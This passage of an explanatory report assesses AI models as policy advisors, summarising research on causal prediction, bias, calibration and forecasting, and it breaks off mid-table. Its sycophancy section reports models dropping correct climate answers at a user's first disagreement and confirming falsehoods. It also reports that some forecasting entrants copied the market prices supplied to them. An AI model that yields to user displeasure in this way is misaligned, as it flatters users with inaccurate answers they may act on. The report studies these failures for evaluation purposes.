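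This objection came up again in August 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, held an essay competition on cluelessness. The competition invited critiques of an argument that *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) had summarised that June, and it drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). In one of the winning entries, Magnus Vinding proposes replacing the yes-or-no rule with degrees of preference. One of his formulas divides the gap between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths, so the result reaches 1 when the ranges stop overlapping. In the bednet example, this gives a preference of 0.76 for granting the wish.

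Elliott Thornley argues that we can still rule out some options. Suppose one reform gains 10 units in one scenario and loses 10 in another, a second does the opposite, and a third loses 1 unit in both. We may be unable to rank any two of them, because which is better depends on how likely each scenario is. But tossing a coin between the first two has an expected value of zero in either scenario, which is better than losing 1, so we can rule out the third reform.

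The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni, and the essays did not significantly change their minds. All three had already written in defence of the problem, so this isn't strong evidence that the replies fail. Clifton's main reservation about Thornley's approach was that an option can be best at one probability in the range and terrible at another.

### Setting aside what nobody can weigh

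Kollin and colleagues propose *bracketing*, which means leaving out the consequences we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In the bednet example, nobody can say which donation is better for future generations. If we leave out those effects, the nets are better by 10 units to 1.

The simplest version goes through the people affected one at a time and drops anyone for whom the better option is unclear. Suppose one policy gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 units to either Bob or Cat, while another gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of Bob and Cat the first policy would leave out. If we have no idea who that is, we can't tell which policy is better for Bob or which is better for Cat. Dropping them both leaves only Ann, so the first policy wins, even though the second is certain to do more good in total (20 units against 11). Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version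 that uses the largest groups whose combined interests we can compare. Here the largest such group is all three people, so the second policy wins.

Even that version can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. DiGiovanni also doubts that the most defensible versions would give much practical guidance, because buying bednets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

The choice of rule matters a great deal, as the bednet numbers show:

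| Rule | Preferred donation |
|---|---|
| Prefer an option only if it is ahead at every probability (maximality) | Neither |
| Choose the option with the better worst case | Wish (6 against −60) |
| Choose the option with the smaller maximum regret | Wish (9 against 66) |
| Compare the midpoints of the ranges | Wish (6 against −22.5) |
| Leave out future generations (bracketing) | Nets (10 against 1) |

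The wish does well partly because the invented range includes cases where the nets make resource depletion more likely, but none where they make it less likely. Still, an advisor who recommends either donation has chosen a rule as well as a set of facts, and should say so.

Bracketing every uncertain effect would be dangerous. Leaving out the effect on jobs, for example, would make almost any minimum wage look good, however high. That effect is uncertain, but researchers can estimate it over five years, so the advisor should include it as a range. The advisor should consider bracketing only effects that nobody can estimate even roughly, and should tell the user what it has left out.

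An advisor can often avoid the problem by stating a time horizon. The Effective Altruism Forum's *CFP* (2026) summarises DiGiovanni's argument that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse for an impartial altruist to determine which action does more good. But a parent who asks about a social media ban probably wants to know about the next few years of their child's life. An advisor shouldn't refuse to answer because it doesn't know what will happen by the year 2500, since that would be equally true of every other question the parent might ask.

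Greaves points out that people choose careers and governments set taxes without being able to weigh all the arguments, and that we would think it unhealthy if this always stopped them from deciding. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, argue that people can rationally make ordinary decisions with simple procedures that ignore the long run. This is less reassuring about a decision like whether to automate most jobs, which may be hard to reverse.

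### Ignorance about facts and disagreement about values

The bednet case combines uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about values. Better studies could settle whether saving children makes the population larger, but whether a larger population is good is partly a question of value. Some philosophers think that an extra happy life makes the world better in itself, while others care only about how well people live on average. Even if they agreed on how the nets affected births and deaths, they could still disagree about whether the nets did more good than harm.

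An advisor can tell which kind of uncertainty is involved by imagining a complete record of what would happen with and without the change. If the record would settle the question, the uncertainty is factual. Suppose the record shows that mass automation doubles everyone's income and leaves most adults without jobs, and that people report being exactly as happy as before. Someone who thinks work has value in itself could call this a loss, while someone who cares only about income and happiness would call it a gain, and more evidence wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

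"Nobody can tell" is the wrong answer in that case, because each of them can tell once they know what they value. The advisor should say what the verdict depends on and give the answer for each view or, as with the minimum wage, say how much weight a person would have to give a value for the verdict to change.

How far Lenman's argument applies to a policy depends partly on how much the user values the far future. Economists often discount later benefits simply because they come later. At 3% a year, a benefit a century from now counts for about 5% of the same benefit today. Most philosophers reject this kind of discounting, but someone who accepts it has much less reason to worry about distant consequences.

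### A test for warranted agnosticism

An advisor is justified in saying that nobody can tell if it can also do the following:

- Name the unknown and explain why it is unknown. "It depends on many factors" doesn't count, and neither does the chance of unforeseen consequences, which every option shares.
- Limit the admission to a particular outcome or period. A policy's effect on politics in 50 years may be unknowable even if its effect on incomes next year is not.
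- Say what is still known, including the sign and rough size of any channel that researchers have measured.
- Say what would change the answer. For a factual unknown, this might be the result of a longer trial. For a disagreement about values, it is a different value weight.

Suppose a user asks whether a national basic income would do more good than harm in the long run. An answer that passes might be:

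> I don't think anyone can say whether it would leave the country better off in 50 years. It might make people more independent of their government or more dependent on it, and trials lasting a few years can't show which. In the short run, if income tax paid for the scheme and existing benefits stayed in place, most poorer households would have more money and most richer ones less. Evidence from a region that had kept a similar scheme for 20 years could change my view of the long run.

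A user who has to vote on the scheme next week still needs a way to decide. The advisor could suggest judging it on its first ten years alone, but should explain that this sets the unknown effects aside without showing that they are small.

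## How well do AI models predict the effects of policies, and in which directions do they err?

The best current AI models can predict the direction of a policy's published effect more than 80% of the time from a short description of the policy and its setting. They do much worse when the policy had no detectable effect or when they have to work out how two effects combine, and questions about net effects often involve both difficulties. Some of their errors also lean consistently in one direction, so a user who asks several models may get the same wrong answer from most of them.

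### Predicting the direction of an effect

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this ability. It contains 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a treatment (such as a higher minimum wage), an outcome (such as employment) and a paragraph about where and when the study took place. The model chooses one of four answers: a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect, or a mixed result, where the direction of the effect differs between groups or analyses. An answer is correct if it matches the result the researchers reported from their preferred analysis.

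Lee and colleagues tested 19 models, twelve from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and seven open models from Meta and Alibaba. In the simplest of three tasks, the model sees only the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got about 84% of the economics findings right, and the average across all 19 models was 69%. A simple statistical program trained on the words in the descriptions got only about 47% right, so the models did more than pick up on obvious cues in the wording.

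Some of the models' correct answers might have come from seeing the papers in training. When asked to identify the study behind each of 68 descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the correct title, journal and at least one author 78% of the time. But models that could identify a paper were no more likely to predict its result correctly. On 101 questions about papers issued after August 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, average accuracy was 72%, compared with 75% on the corresponding older questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 79% to 84%. With so few questions, changes of this size could be partly due to chance. The scores on newer papers are the better guide to how accurately a model would answer users' questions, which are mostly about reforms that nobody has studied yet.

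The answer key also contains errors, so a model that predicted every effect correctly would still be marked wrong on some findings. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini extracted the findings from the papers, and three other models scored them and removed 27%. Three economics professors then checked a sample of 206 findings and approved 87% of those that had passed the filter. Even a correctly extracted finding may be wrong about the policy, since reanalyses of published studies don't always reach the original conclusion.

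The labels also omit the size of an effect. A model that predicts a minimum wage will lower employment is scored as correct whether the study found a loss of 500 jobs or 500,000. So even perfect predictions of these labels would not answer the hypothetical town's question about total earnings.

### Missing the policies that do nothing

When a study had found no significant effect, the models were right only 19% of the time, compared with 78% for increases and 64% for decreases. Choosing one of the four answers at random would have been right 25% of the time. The 19% is an average over all three tasks, one of which deliberately gives the models false information, but the average is no higher without that task. In the simplest task, the models recognised 18% of the null results in economics and 10% in finance.

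This is the most worrying result for net-effect questions. When a reform's opposing effects are about equally strong, its net effect is close to zero, and a model that rarely predicts "no effect" will usually miss this. At 19% accuracy, a model would identify only about 6 of 30 reforms that make no detectable difference to the outcome. Users are unlikely to think of this possibility themselves, because both supporters and opponents of a reform tend to assume that it will do something.

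Part of the problem arises because top journals mostly publish findings with a clear direction. At most 18% of the economics findings in the simplest task can have had no significant effect or a mixed one, because otherwise the average score could not have reached 69%. A model that is unsure about a paper in one of these journals is therefore right to predict an effect. But users are asking about the world, where policies that achieve nothing are probably much more common than in the *American Economic Review*. An advisor should therefore give "no noticeable effect" a higher probability than its reading of the literature suggests.

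The label "no significant effect" is also ambiguous. It means that the study could not distinguish the effect from zero, which can happen because the effect is tiny or because the study was small. If the best estimate is a gain of 3 percentage points with a margin of error of 4, the test's correct answer is "no significant effect", and a model that predicts an increase is marked wrong even though it may be right. The 19% therefore probably overstates how badly models predict the actual effects.

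Models make a similar mistake when they simulate people in experiments. *A large-scale replication of scenario-based experiments in psychology and management using large language models* (Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou, 2025) used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 to simulate the participants in 156 published experiments. When the original study had found no effect, the simulated version produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time. Simulated participants vary less than real people, which makes even a trivial difference between groups look significant. A model asked to simulate citizens' responses to a reform may likewise predict effects that real citizens would not show.

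### When a precedent misleads

People who ask about a policy often mention somewhere that has tried it, and a model that searches the web will find other examples. The second task in *EconCausal* tests how such an example affects a model's prediction. Lee and colleagues formed 415 pairs of comparable findings from studies in different settings. The model is given the result of one study and has to predict the result of the other. One pair concerns the effect of a higher subsidy on how many people take out insurance. One of its findings comes from a field experiment in the Chinese province of Jiangxi, and the other from a subsidised insurance scheme with records from 2009 onwards.

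The two studies had the same result in 70% of the pairs, so a program that always copied the example would score 70%. The models averaged 75% overall and 44% on the 124 pairs where the results differed and copying always fails.

To find out whether the example was to blame, the researchers ran the same questions with no example and with an unrelated one:

| What the model saw | Accuracy when the two studies agreed | Accuracy when they differed |
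|---|---|---|
| No example | 83% | 56% |
| An unrelated finding | 79% | 52% |
| A related finding | 88% | 44% |

Seeing a real study of nearly the same policy improved models' predictions when the study's result pointed in the right direction, but worsened them by more when it pointed in the wrong direction. Overall, the gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out, because the average model failed to distinguish results that would carry over from those that wouldn't.

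The average hides large differences between models, though, and newer ones do much better:

| Model | One setting, no example (economics) | Example with a different result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 40% |
| Average of all 19 | 69% | 44% |

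Gemini 3.1 Pro can therefore mostly adapt a finding to a new setting. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and their makers' newer models may well score higher. Errors on null results may take longer to fix. On the economics findings in the simplest task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 0.84 but scored only 0.61 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the four answers equal weight, so it was still much weaker on some answers than on others.

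In the third task, the researchers falsified the example's result without telling the model. Average accuracy fell to 59%. Each pair appeared three times, each time with a different false result, and in 49% of cases the model changed its prediction at least once, although the policy it was asked about had not changed. When the researchers raised GPT-5 from low to high reasoning effort and turned on extended thinking in Claude Haiku, average accuracy on samples of these questions fell by 9.7 points, because the models agreed with the false result more often.

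A user who misremembers the outcome of a basic income trial could therefore easily get a wrong prediction about their own country. An advisor could protect against this by making its own prediction before considering the outcome the user reports. If the two disagree, it should look for a difference between the trial's setting and the user's country that would explain why, and mention the disagreement if it finds none.

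Three economists answered ten of the same questions per task. They did about as well as the models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic when given a true example (70% against 69%), and better when the example had a different result (47% against 36%). They did worse when given no example (36% against 56% in economics, 70% against 92% in finance) or a false one (23% against 50%). Each answer changes an economist's score by ten points, two of the three appear to be co-authors of the study, and their subfields didn't always match the questions. The comparison is too small to show that models beat economists, but it suggests that the questions are hard for anyone working from a short description, and that people trust false precedents too.

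### Judging the evidence

An advisor with web access can look up research instead of relying on memory, but it then has to judge what each study shows. Some of the newest evidence on how well models do this comes from a report on climate information by UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and University College London. They tested up to 33 leading models and presented the report at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, but the top scores for deciding whether a given finding counted for or against a claim were only 71% to 77%.

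*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested the more demanding skill of designing a study that could measure a policy's effect. Models were given the policy, setting and research aim from each of 744 published studies of real policies, but not the method. They had to propose a way to isolate the policy's effect, choose what to measure, state the assumptions their method needed and say how to check them. A separate program graded each proposal by comparing it with what the original researchers had done.

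OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored highest of the models tested, at 0.578 overall. It chose the same type of statistical model as the original study 49.3% of the time. A system of seven AI agents that divides the work into designing, analysing and criticising a study raised scores by up to 25.1%. Researchers can often measure the same effect in more than one valid way, so a proposal that differs from the published study isn't necessarily wrong.

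Knowing how to design a sound study matters even to an advisor that will never run one, because without that skill it may be wrong about which evidence should change its answer. For example, it might tell a parent to wait and see whether teenagers become happier after a social media ban. That comparison would be misleading if their mood was already improving before the ban. Comparing them with similar teenagers in a country without a ban would be more useful because it provides a baseline.

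### From single effects to a total

Answering a net-effect question also requires estimating how large the effects are, and most of the evidence on how well models do this comes from experiments on individuals. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how different kinds of people would respond and used the simulated responses to predict each effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match in relative size, and were at least as good as those of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training data.

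Progress up to that point had been fast. Steffen Lippert and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, tested how well two OpenAI models and 119 experts predicted the results of a large experiment about emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the experts' average forecast and 0.07 for forecasts by GPT-3.5, its predecessor.

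A high correlation between predicted and actual effects is less useful for net-effect questions than it seems, because it doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. If three treatments raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is three times the actual effect. GPT-4's predictions in Hewitt and Ashokkumar's study tended to be too large, and Cui, Li and Zhou found the same in their simulated experiments.

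Such errors can reverse the overall verdict if they are proportionally larger for some effects than for others. Suppose a reform raises employment by 5 points through one channel and lowers it by 3 through another, for a net gain of 2. A model that doubles both effects will predict a gain of 4, which has the right sign, but one that doubles only the harmful effect will predict a loss of 1. An advisor that overestimates whichever channel people write about most will make the second kind of error, which none of these experiments tests for.

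These experiments also measure something much simpler than the effect of a reform. Participants typically read a message or a short scenario and answer questions minutes later. Their rent and wages don't change, and the results don't depend on how millions of other people respond. The results are a good reason to trust a model's guess about how voters would react to the phrase "universal basic income", but only a weak reason to trust its guess about the policy's effect on employment.

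Models do particularly badly when effects depend on each other. The climate report included 656 questions about policy. When asked how a single measure, such as a coal tax, would affect global temperature by 2100, the best model scored 94.5%, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026). The researchers also asked whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. Global Issues reports that the models averaged 33.8% on these questions, about what random guessing among three answers would give. Comparing the best model with an average exaggerates the drop, but *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) also describes the models as relatively good at individual policies and barely above chance at interactions. The correct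 answers must themselves come from a simulation, since nobody has observed the year 2100.

The models missed how policies interact. In a made-up case, a coal tax alone would cut a country's emissions by 20 million tonnes a year, and a ban on coal power alone would cut them by 50 million. Together they would cut emissions by little more than 50 million, because the ban would leave hardly any coal to tax. Other policies strengthen each other. Electric cars save more carbon when their electricity comes from wind instead of coal, so subsidising both electric cars and wind power can cut emissions by more than the sum of their separate effects.

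Cui, Li and Zhou's simulated experiments had a similar weakness. The three models reproduced 73% to 81% of the original main effects, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

The parts of a sweeping reform often interact. A basic income that replaces existing benefits is a very different policy from one added to them, and a rise in the minimum wage does less if the basic income has already led people to turn down badly paid jobs. A model that can predict each effect separately may simply add them up. An advisor should at least check whether one part of a package reduces the effect of another, as the coal ban does with the tax. If it can't work out how two parts interact, it should widen its range instead of assuming that they don't.

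### A lean towards intervention

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) looks for errors that consistently favour one side of politics, rather than random ones. It uses cases from the *EconCausal* findings where people who favour government action to correct market failures and reduce inequality would expect different results from people who prefer to leave outcomes to the market. For example, the pro-market side would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while the pro-intervention side would expect employment to hold up.

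About a tenth of the findings (1,056) were contested. All 20 models did worse on these than on the rest. The closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, averaged 61% on contested findings and 75% on the others. The published result matched what the pro-intervention school expected in 507 of the contested cases and what the pro-market school expected in 371.

The 20 models averaged 70% accuracy when the evidence favoured the pro-intervention school and 60% when it favoured the pro-market school. Seventeen of them had a gap in this direction. The gap was larger for open models (14.2 points) than for closed ones (8.5 points), and it persisted across five wordings of the prompt. It also varied a lot by subject, from 20.2 points in health care and 14.7 in welfare and redistribution to 1.0 in trade.

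Claude was the main exception. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.9 points more accurate when the evidence favoured the pro-market school, and Opus 4.6 was 3.3 points more accurate. With a few hundred questions on each side, gaps this small could easily be chance. These models therefore look roughly even-handed, which shows that a capable model need not have the lean.

The researchers tested whether the gap arose because the pro-market findings were harder to predict. They had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of every question from 1 to 5, then matched each pro-intervention finding with a pro-market one on the same theme and of the same difficulty, which left 352 of each. The gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models still had it. However, if GPT-5 mini shares the lean, it may underrate the difficulty of the questions that the lean makes hard, so the matching may not fully account for difficulty.

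The models could also show this accuracy gap without any ideological bias. The pro-intervention school was right in 58% of the 878 cases, and a model that has learned this from the literature will favour that side in uncertain cases. A model that picked the pro-intervention answer at random 60% of the time would be right in 60% of the cases where that school is right and 40% of the others, a gap of 20 points. Counting only answers that matched one school or the other, the tested models picked the pro-intervention answer 59.5% of the time, close to the 58% of cases in which it was right. Matching cases for difficulty doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model that answers questions one at a time can't detect that the sample has been balanced.

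The models' errors also suggest a modest lean towards intervention. Out of every 100 errors, those favouring intervention outnumbered those favouring the market by about two for closed models and about seven for open models. Lee and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as ideological, but the figures fit just as well with models that tend to predict the more common result, plus a slight additional lean. Whatever the cause, a model is more likely to be wrong about a health programme that backfired, which is the less common result, than about one that worked.

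The weakest part of the study is how it labeled what each school would expect. Four AI models (GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok) chose the labels by majority vote without seeing the results, and relatives of all four were among the models tested. An AI model's idea of what a pro-market economist would predict may be a caricature, in which case the study partly measures how often actual results differ from the caricature. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the labels and accepted 94% and 98% of them, but they were only asked whether each label was valid. People are more likely to accept a reasonable-looking label than to come up with the same one themselves, so a stronger check would have had economists from both schools write down their own expectations first.

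As a precaution, an advisor should search specifically for studies in which a similar programme failed, especially in health and welfare, rather than shift every answer towards the market. Such a shift would make it worse at trade questions, where the average gap is close to zero, and a Claude model might have nothing to correct.

### A preference for what already exists

Models also seem less likely to recommend a plan if it involves change. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) summarises a study in *Environmental Research Communications* that put each of more than 7,500 questions to at least six of 11 models, for nearly 55,000 prompts in total. The questions covered car purchases, recipes, home heating and policies that affect the climate. When asked whether to go ahead with a plan, the models answered yes 70% of the time if it was already in place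 and 34% of the time if it was new.

Favouring an existing plan can be sensible, because people have adapted to it, replacing it costs money, and its effects are better known than those of a new plan. But the models leaned towards the existing option even where a change was already well under way. They recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where most new cars are electric, than to users in Canada, but in both countries they recommended them less often than people bought them. This may be partly because the models learned about the car market from text written when electric cars were rarer.

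An earlier study of four chatbots found similar caution in their answers about nine environmental problems. The chatbots consistently proposed incremental solutions and emphasised the responsibility of governments over that of businesses and investors, according to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*.

These studies mostly tested recommendations, which depend on values as well as predictions, so a model may recommend caution without expecting the change to fail. Still, nearly every question about a sweeping societal change concerns something new, so a reluctance to endorse new plans will affect most of an advisor's verdicts. This reluctance could also partly cancel the lean towards intervention. For example, a model might be too optimistic about a basic income's effects on health and too wary of introducing one, and its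 verdict could then look balanced without being accurate.

One way to detect a bias toward the status quo is to swap the baseline. A user can ask a model whether a country without rent control should introduce it, and whether an otherwise identical country that has always had it should abolish it. If the answer to both is no, the model should explain why. The cost of switching might be a good enough reason, but the model should then be able to estimate that cost, and a user planning for the next 50 years may not care much about it. Seth Wynes, a professor at Waterloo, suggests a simpler remedy, which is for users to ask the chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

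### Giving way to the user

A model can also abandon a good answer when the user disagrees, which is called *sycophancy*. In the UNESCO report, researchers tested 15 models by disputing climate answers the models had gotten right, first with simple disagreement, then by claiming expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that every model gave up correct answers after repeated prompting, and that models confirmed false statements, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

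About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the user's first sign of disagreement, before the user had offered any evidence, so these changes were responses to the user's displeasure rather than to an argument.

These were established facts, each supported by a large literature. An estimate of how a basic income would affect employment has much weaker support, so a model may abandon it even more readily when a user objects. It would then give answers with false confidence, telling a supporter that the reform would work and an opponent that it would fail.

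The test only challenged correct answers, so a developer could get a perfect score by training a model never to change its answer. Such a model would be a bad policy advisor, because users often have knowledge about their own town or trade that the model lacks. A fairer test would also include wrong answers and sound objections, and would reward a model for changing its answer when it should.

Accuracy also depended on the language of the question. The researchers tested five models in 13 languages, and average accuracy on climate questions was 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A person in Kenya who asks in Swahili about the cash transfer programme in their own county may therefore get a worse answer than an economist in London who asks about it in English.

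An advisor can better resist unsupported pushback by saying in its first answer what would change its mind. Suppose it has told a parent that a social media ban would probably have little effect on teenagers' mood, and that the best reason to think otherwise would be a trial in which most teenagers really did leave the platforms. If the parent replies "I don't think that's right", the advisor has no new reason to change its estimate, so it can politely say so and ask what they have seen. If the parent replies that nearly all the children at their daughter's school closed their accounts last year and seem much happier, the advisor should become more confident that teenagers would comply, but only a little more hopeful about the ban, because this is one school with no baseline.

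## Do AI models know how sure to be?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about events a few months away. But a forecaster can correctly predict an event without knowing what any policy contributed to it, so this record is weaker evidence that AI can judge net effects. The words models use also don't reliably match their confidence, so a good estimate can sound too firm or too vague to the user.

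### How accurate are AI forecasts?

Researchers call the people who kept doing well in Tetlock's tournaments *superforecasters* and use them as the standard for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Some are about data series, such as interest rates or temperatures. Others come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events such as elections or estimate how likely those events are.

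In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Its Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute later projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

AI reached that level sooner. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On questions from prediction platforms, the system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

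The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters since 2024. The table shows the average score per question of a team of leading bots against a team of professionals. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
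| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

If the two teams had been equally good in summer 2026, a gap at least that large would have appeared about 94% of the time. The professionals may still have a modest advantage. The spring tournament had 297 scored questions, with a margin of error from −4.9 to +2.4.

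Only the best bots judge well how sure to be. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Professionals took six of the top ten places in the individual rankings, including the top four. In spring, they took nine of the top ten.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and haven't competed since. The institute therefore has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this problem, and its results are similar.

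A more important objection for policy advice is that some AI systems copy the current market price or crowd estimate that ForecastBench gives them for questions from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market value for 26 of 122 questions. In August 2026, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench entrants with the prices they had received. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

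When an AI advisor is asked whether a bill will pass, it can sensibly use a prediction market's price as its probability. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a study of about a million questions on four platforms, which found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas. Markets don't set a price on whether a basic income would do more good than harm, so an advisor can't answer that question the same way.

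Models without prices or web access do much worse. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. On events after the models' training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Always answering with the base rate would have scored 0.216, so the Claude models reduced the error by only 11% to 15%. The newer versions were no better than the older ones. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is several releases old, so current models may do better. Even so, a user who asks a chatbot without web search gets forecasts closer to these than to Cassi's.

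### Accuracy and calibration

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score even though only one of them knows how sure to be. Suppose each judges 100 claims. One is always 70% sure of its answer and is right 70% of the time. The other is always 95% sure but is right only 77% of the time.

| Forecaster | Stated confidence | Right | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
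| Cautious | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Bold | 95% | 77% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The figures for calibration error and resolution come from a standard way of splitting the score, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set out:

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + calibration error − resolution

Here *b* is the share of claims that are true, so the first term is 0.25. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of claims given that probability that are true. Resolution, which measures informativeness, is the average squared gap between that share and *b*.

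A leaderboard would rank these forecasters equally, but the bold one would mislead a user who took "95%" literally. Its mistake is also easier to fix, because anyone who has seen its record could replace every "95%" with "77%", which would lower its score to 0.18. The cautious forecaster can improve only by learning more about the claims.

Most of the evidence suggests that AI models are overconfident unless someone corrects them. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers AI forecasters close to the top human level but sometimes too confident in their reasoning. However, the 2025 paper on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that supplies models with news and market data, reported small calibration errors for many models.

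The best forecasting systems often correct their initial forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. It combines several forecasts and then adjusts the result for calibration, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well calibrated a chatbot's first answer will be.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a small model to make this kind of correction. It takes a question and another model's forecast, then gives a range of probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. They trained it on 7,824 questions with known outcomes, along with data on how much human forecasts varied. On later questions, its forecasts were generally better calibrated than those corrected by older methods. The width of its range also predicted forecasting errors better than the original model's stated confidence did.

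The width of the range matters because two forecasters can both say 60% with very different amounts of evidence. One with plenty of evidence might say 60%, give or take 7 points, while one with hardly any might say 60%, give or take 20. Both would get the same Brier score, but the second should be much readier to revise its forecast when a new study appears. An advisor can show this difference by giving an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

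### Why a good record may not carry over to net effects

A developer can correct an overconfident model only by counting how often its "95%" claims came true. Nobody can do this for claims about the net effects of national reforms, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. A correction based on forecasts of elections and interest rates might help, but it could be badly wrong if models are overconfident about elections and underconfident about reforms.

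The time horizons differ too. Metaculus's spring tournament covered events between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but Good Judgment notes that most of the questions resolved so far had the shortest horizons. A ten-year question from 2024 won't resolve until 2034, long after the model that answered it has gone out of use.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) scored human predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Skill at long-range forecasting therefore seems possible, but it depends on the subject. An AI advisor that forecasts elections well shouldn't assume it can do the same for the effects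 of basic income.

A sweeping reform also changes the conditions a forecaster learned from. A model may know how often unemployment rises in countries with ordinary welfare systems, but that rate may not apply to a country that introduces a generous basic income. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists calibration under changed conditions among the problems for future research to solve.

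### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may be unable to tell whether a policy helps or harms. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small mathematical example that applies equally to a local policy.

Suppose towns change their subsidy for businesses every year, and a model forecasts each town's job growth without seeing the change. Let *x* be the growth a town would have if its subsidy stayed the same, which the model knows. Let *a* be the change in the subsidy, and let *e* be the effect of each extra unit of subsidy. Apart from random variation, job growth is:

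*x* + *e* × *a*

In one of two possible worlds, towns have raised the subsidy by 1 unit on average, and each extra unit adds 1 point of growth. In the other, towns have cut the subsidy by 1 unit on average, and each extra unit removes 1 point of growth.

| | Average change in subsidy (*a*) | Effect of each extra unit (*e*) | Average job growth | Effect of raising the subsidy by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
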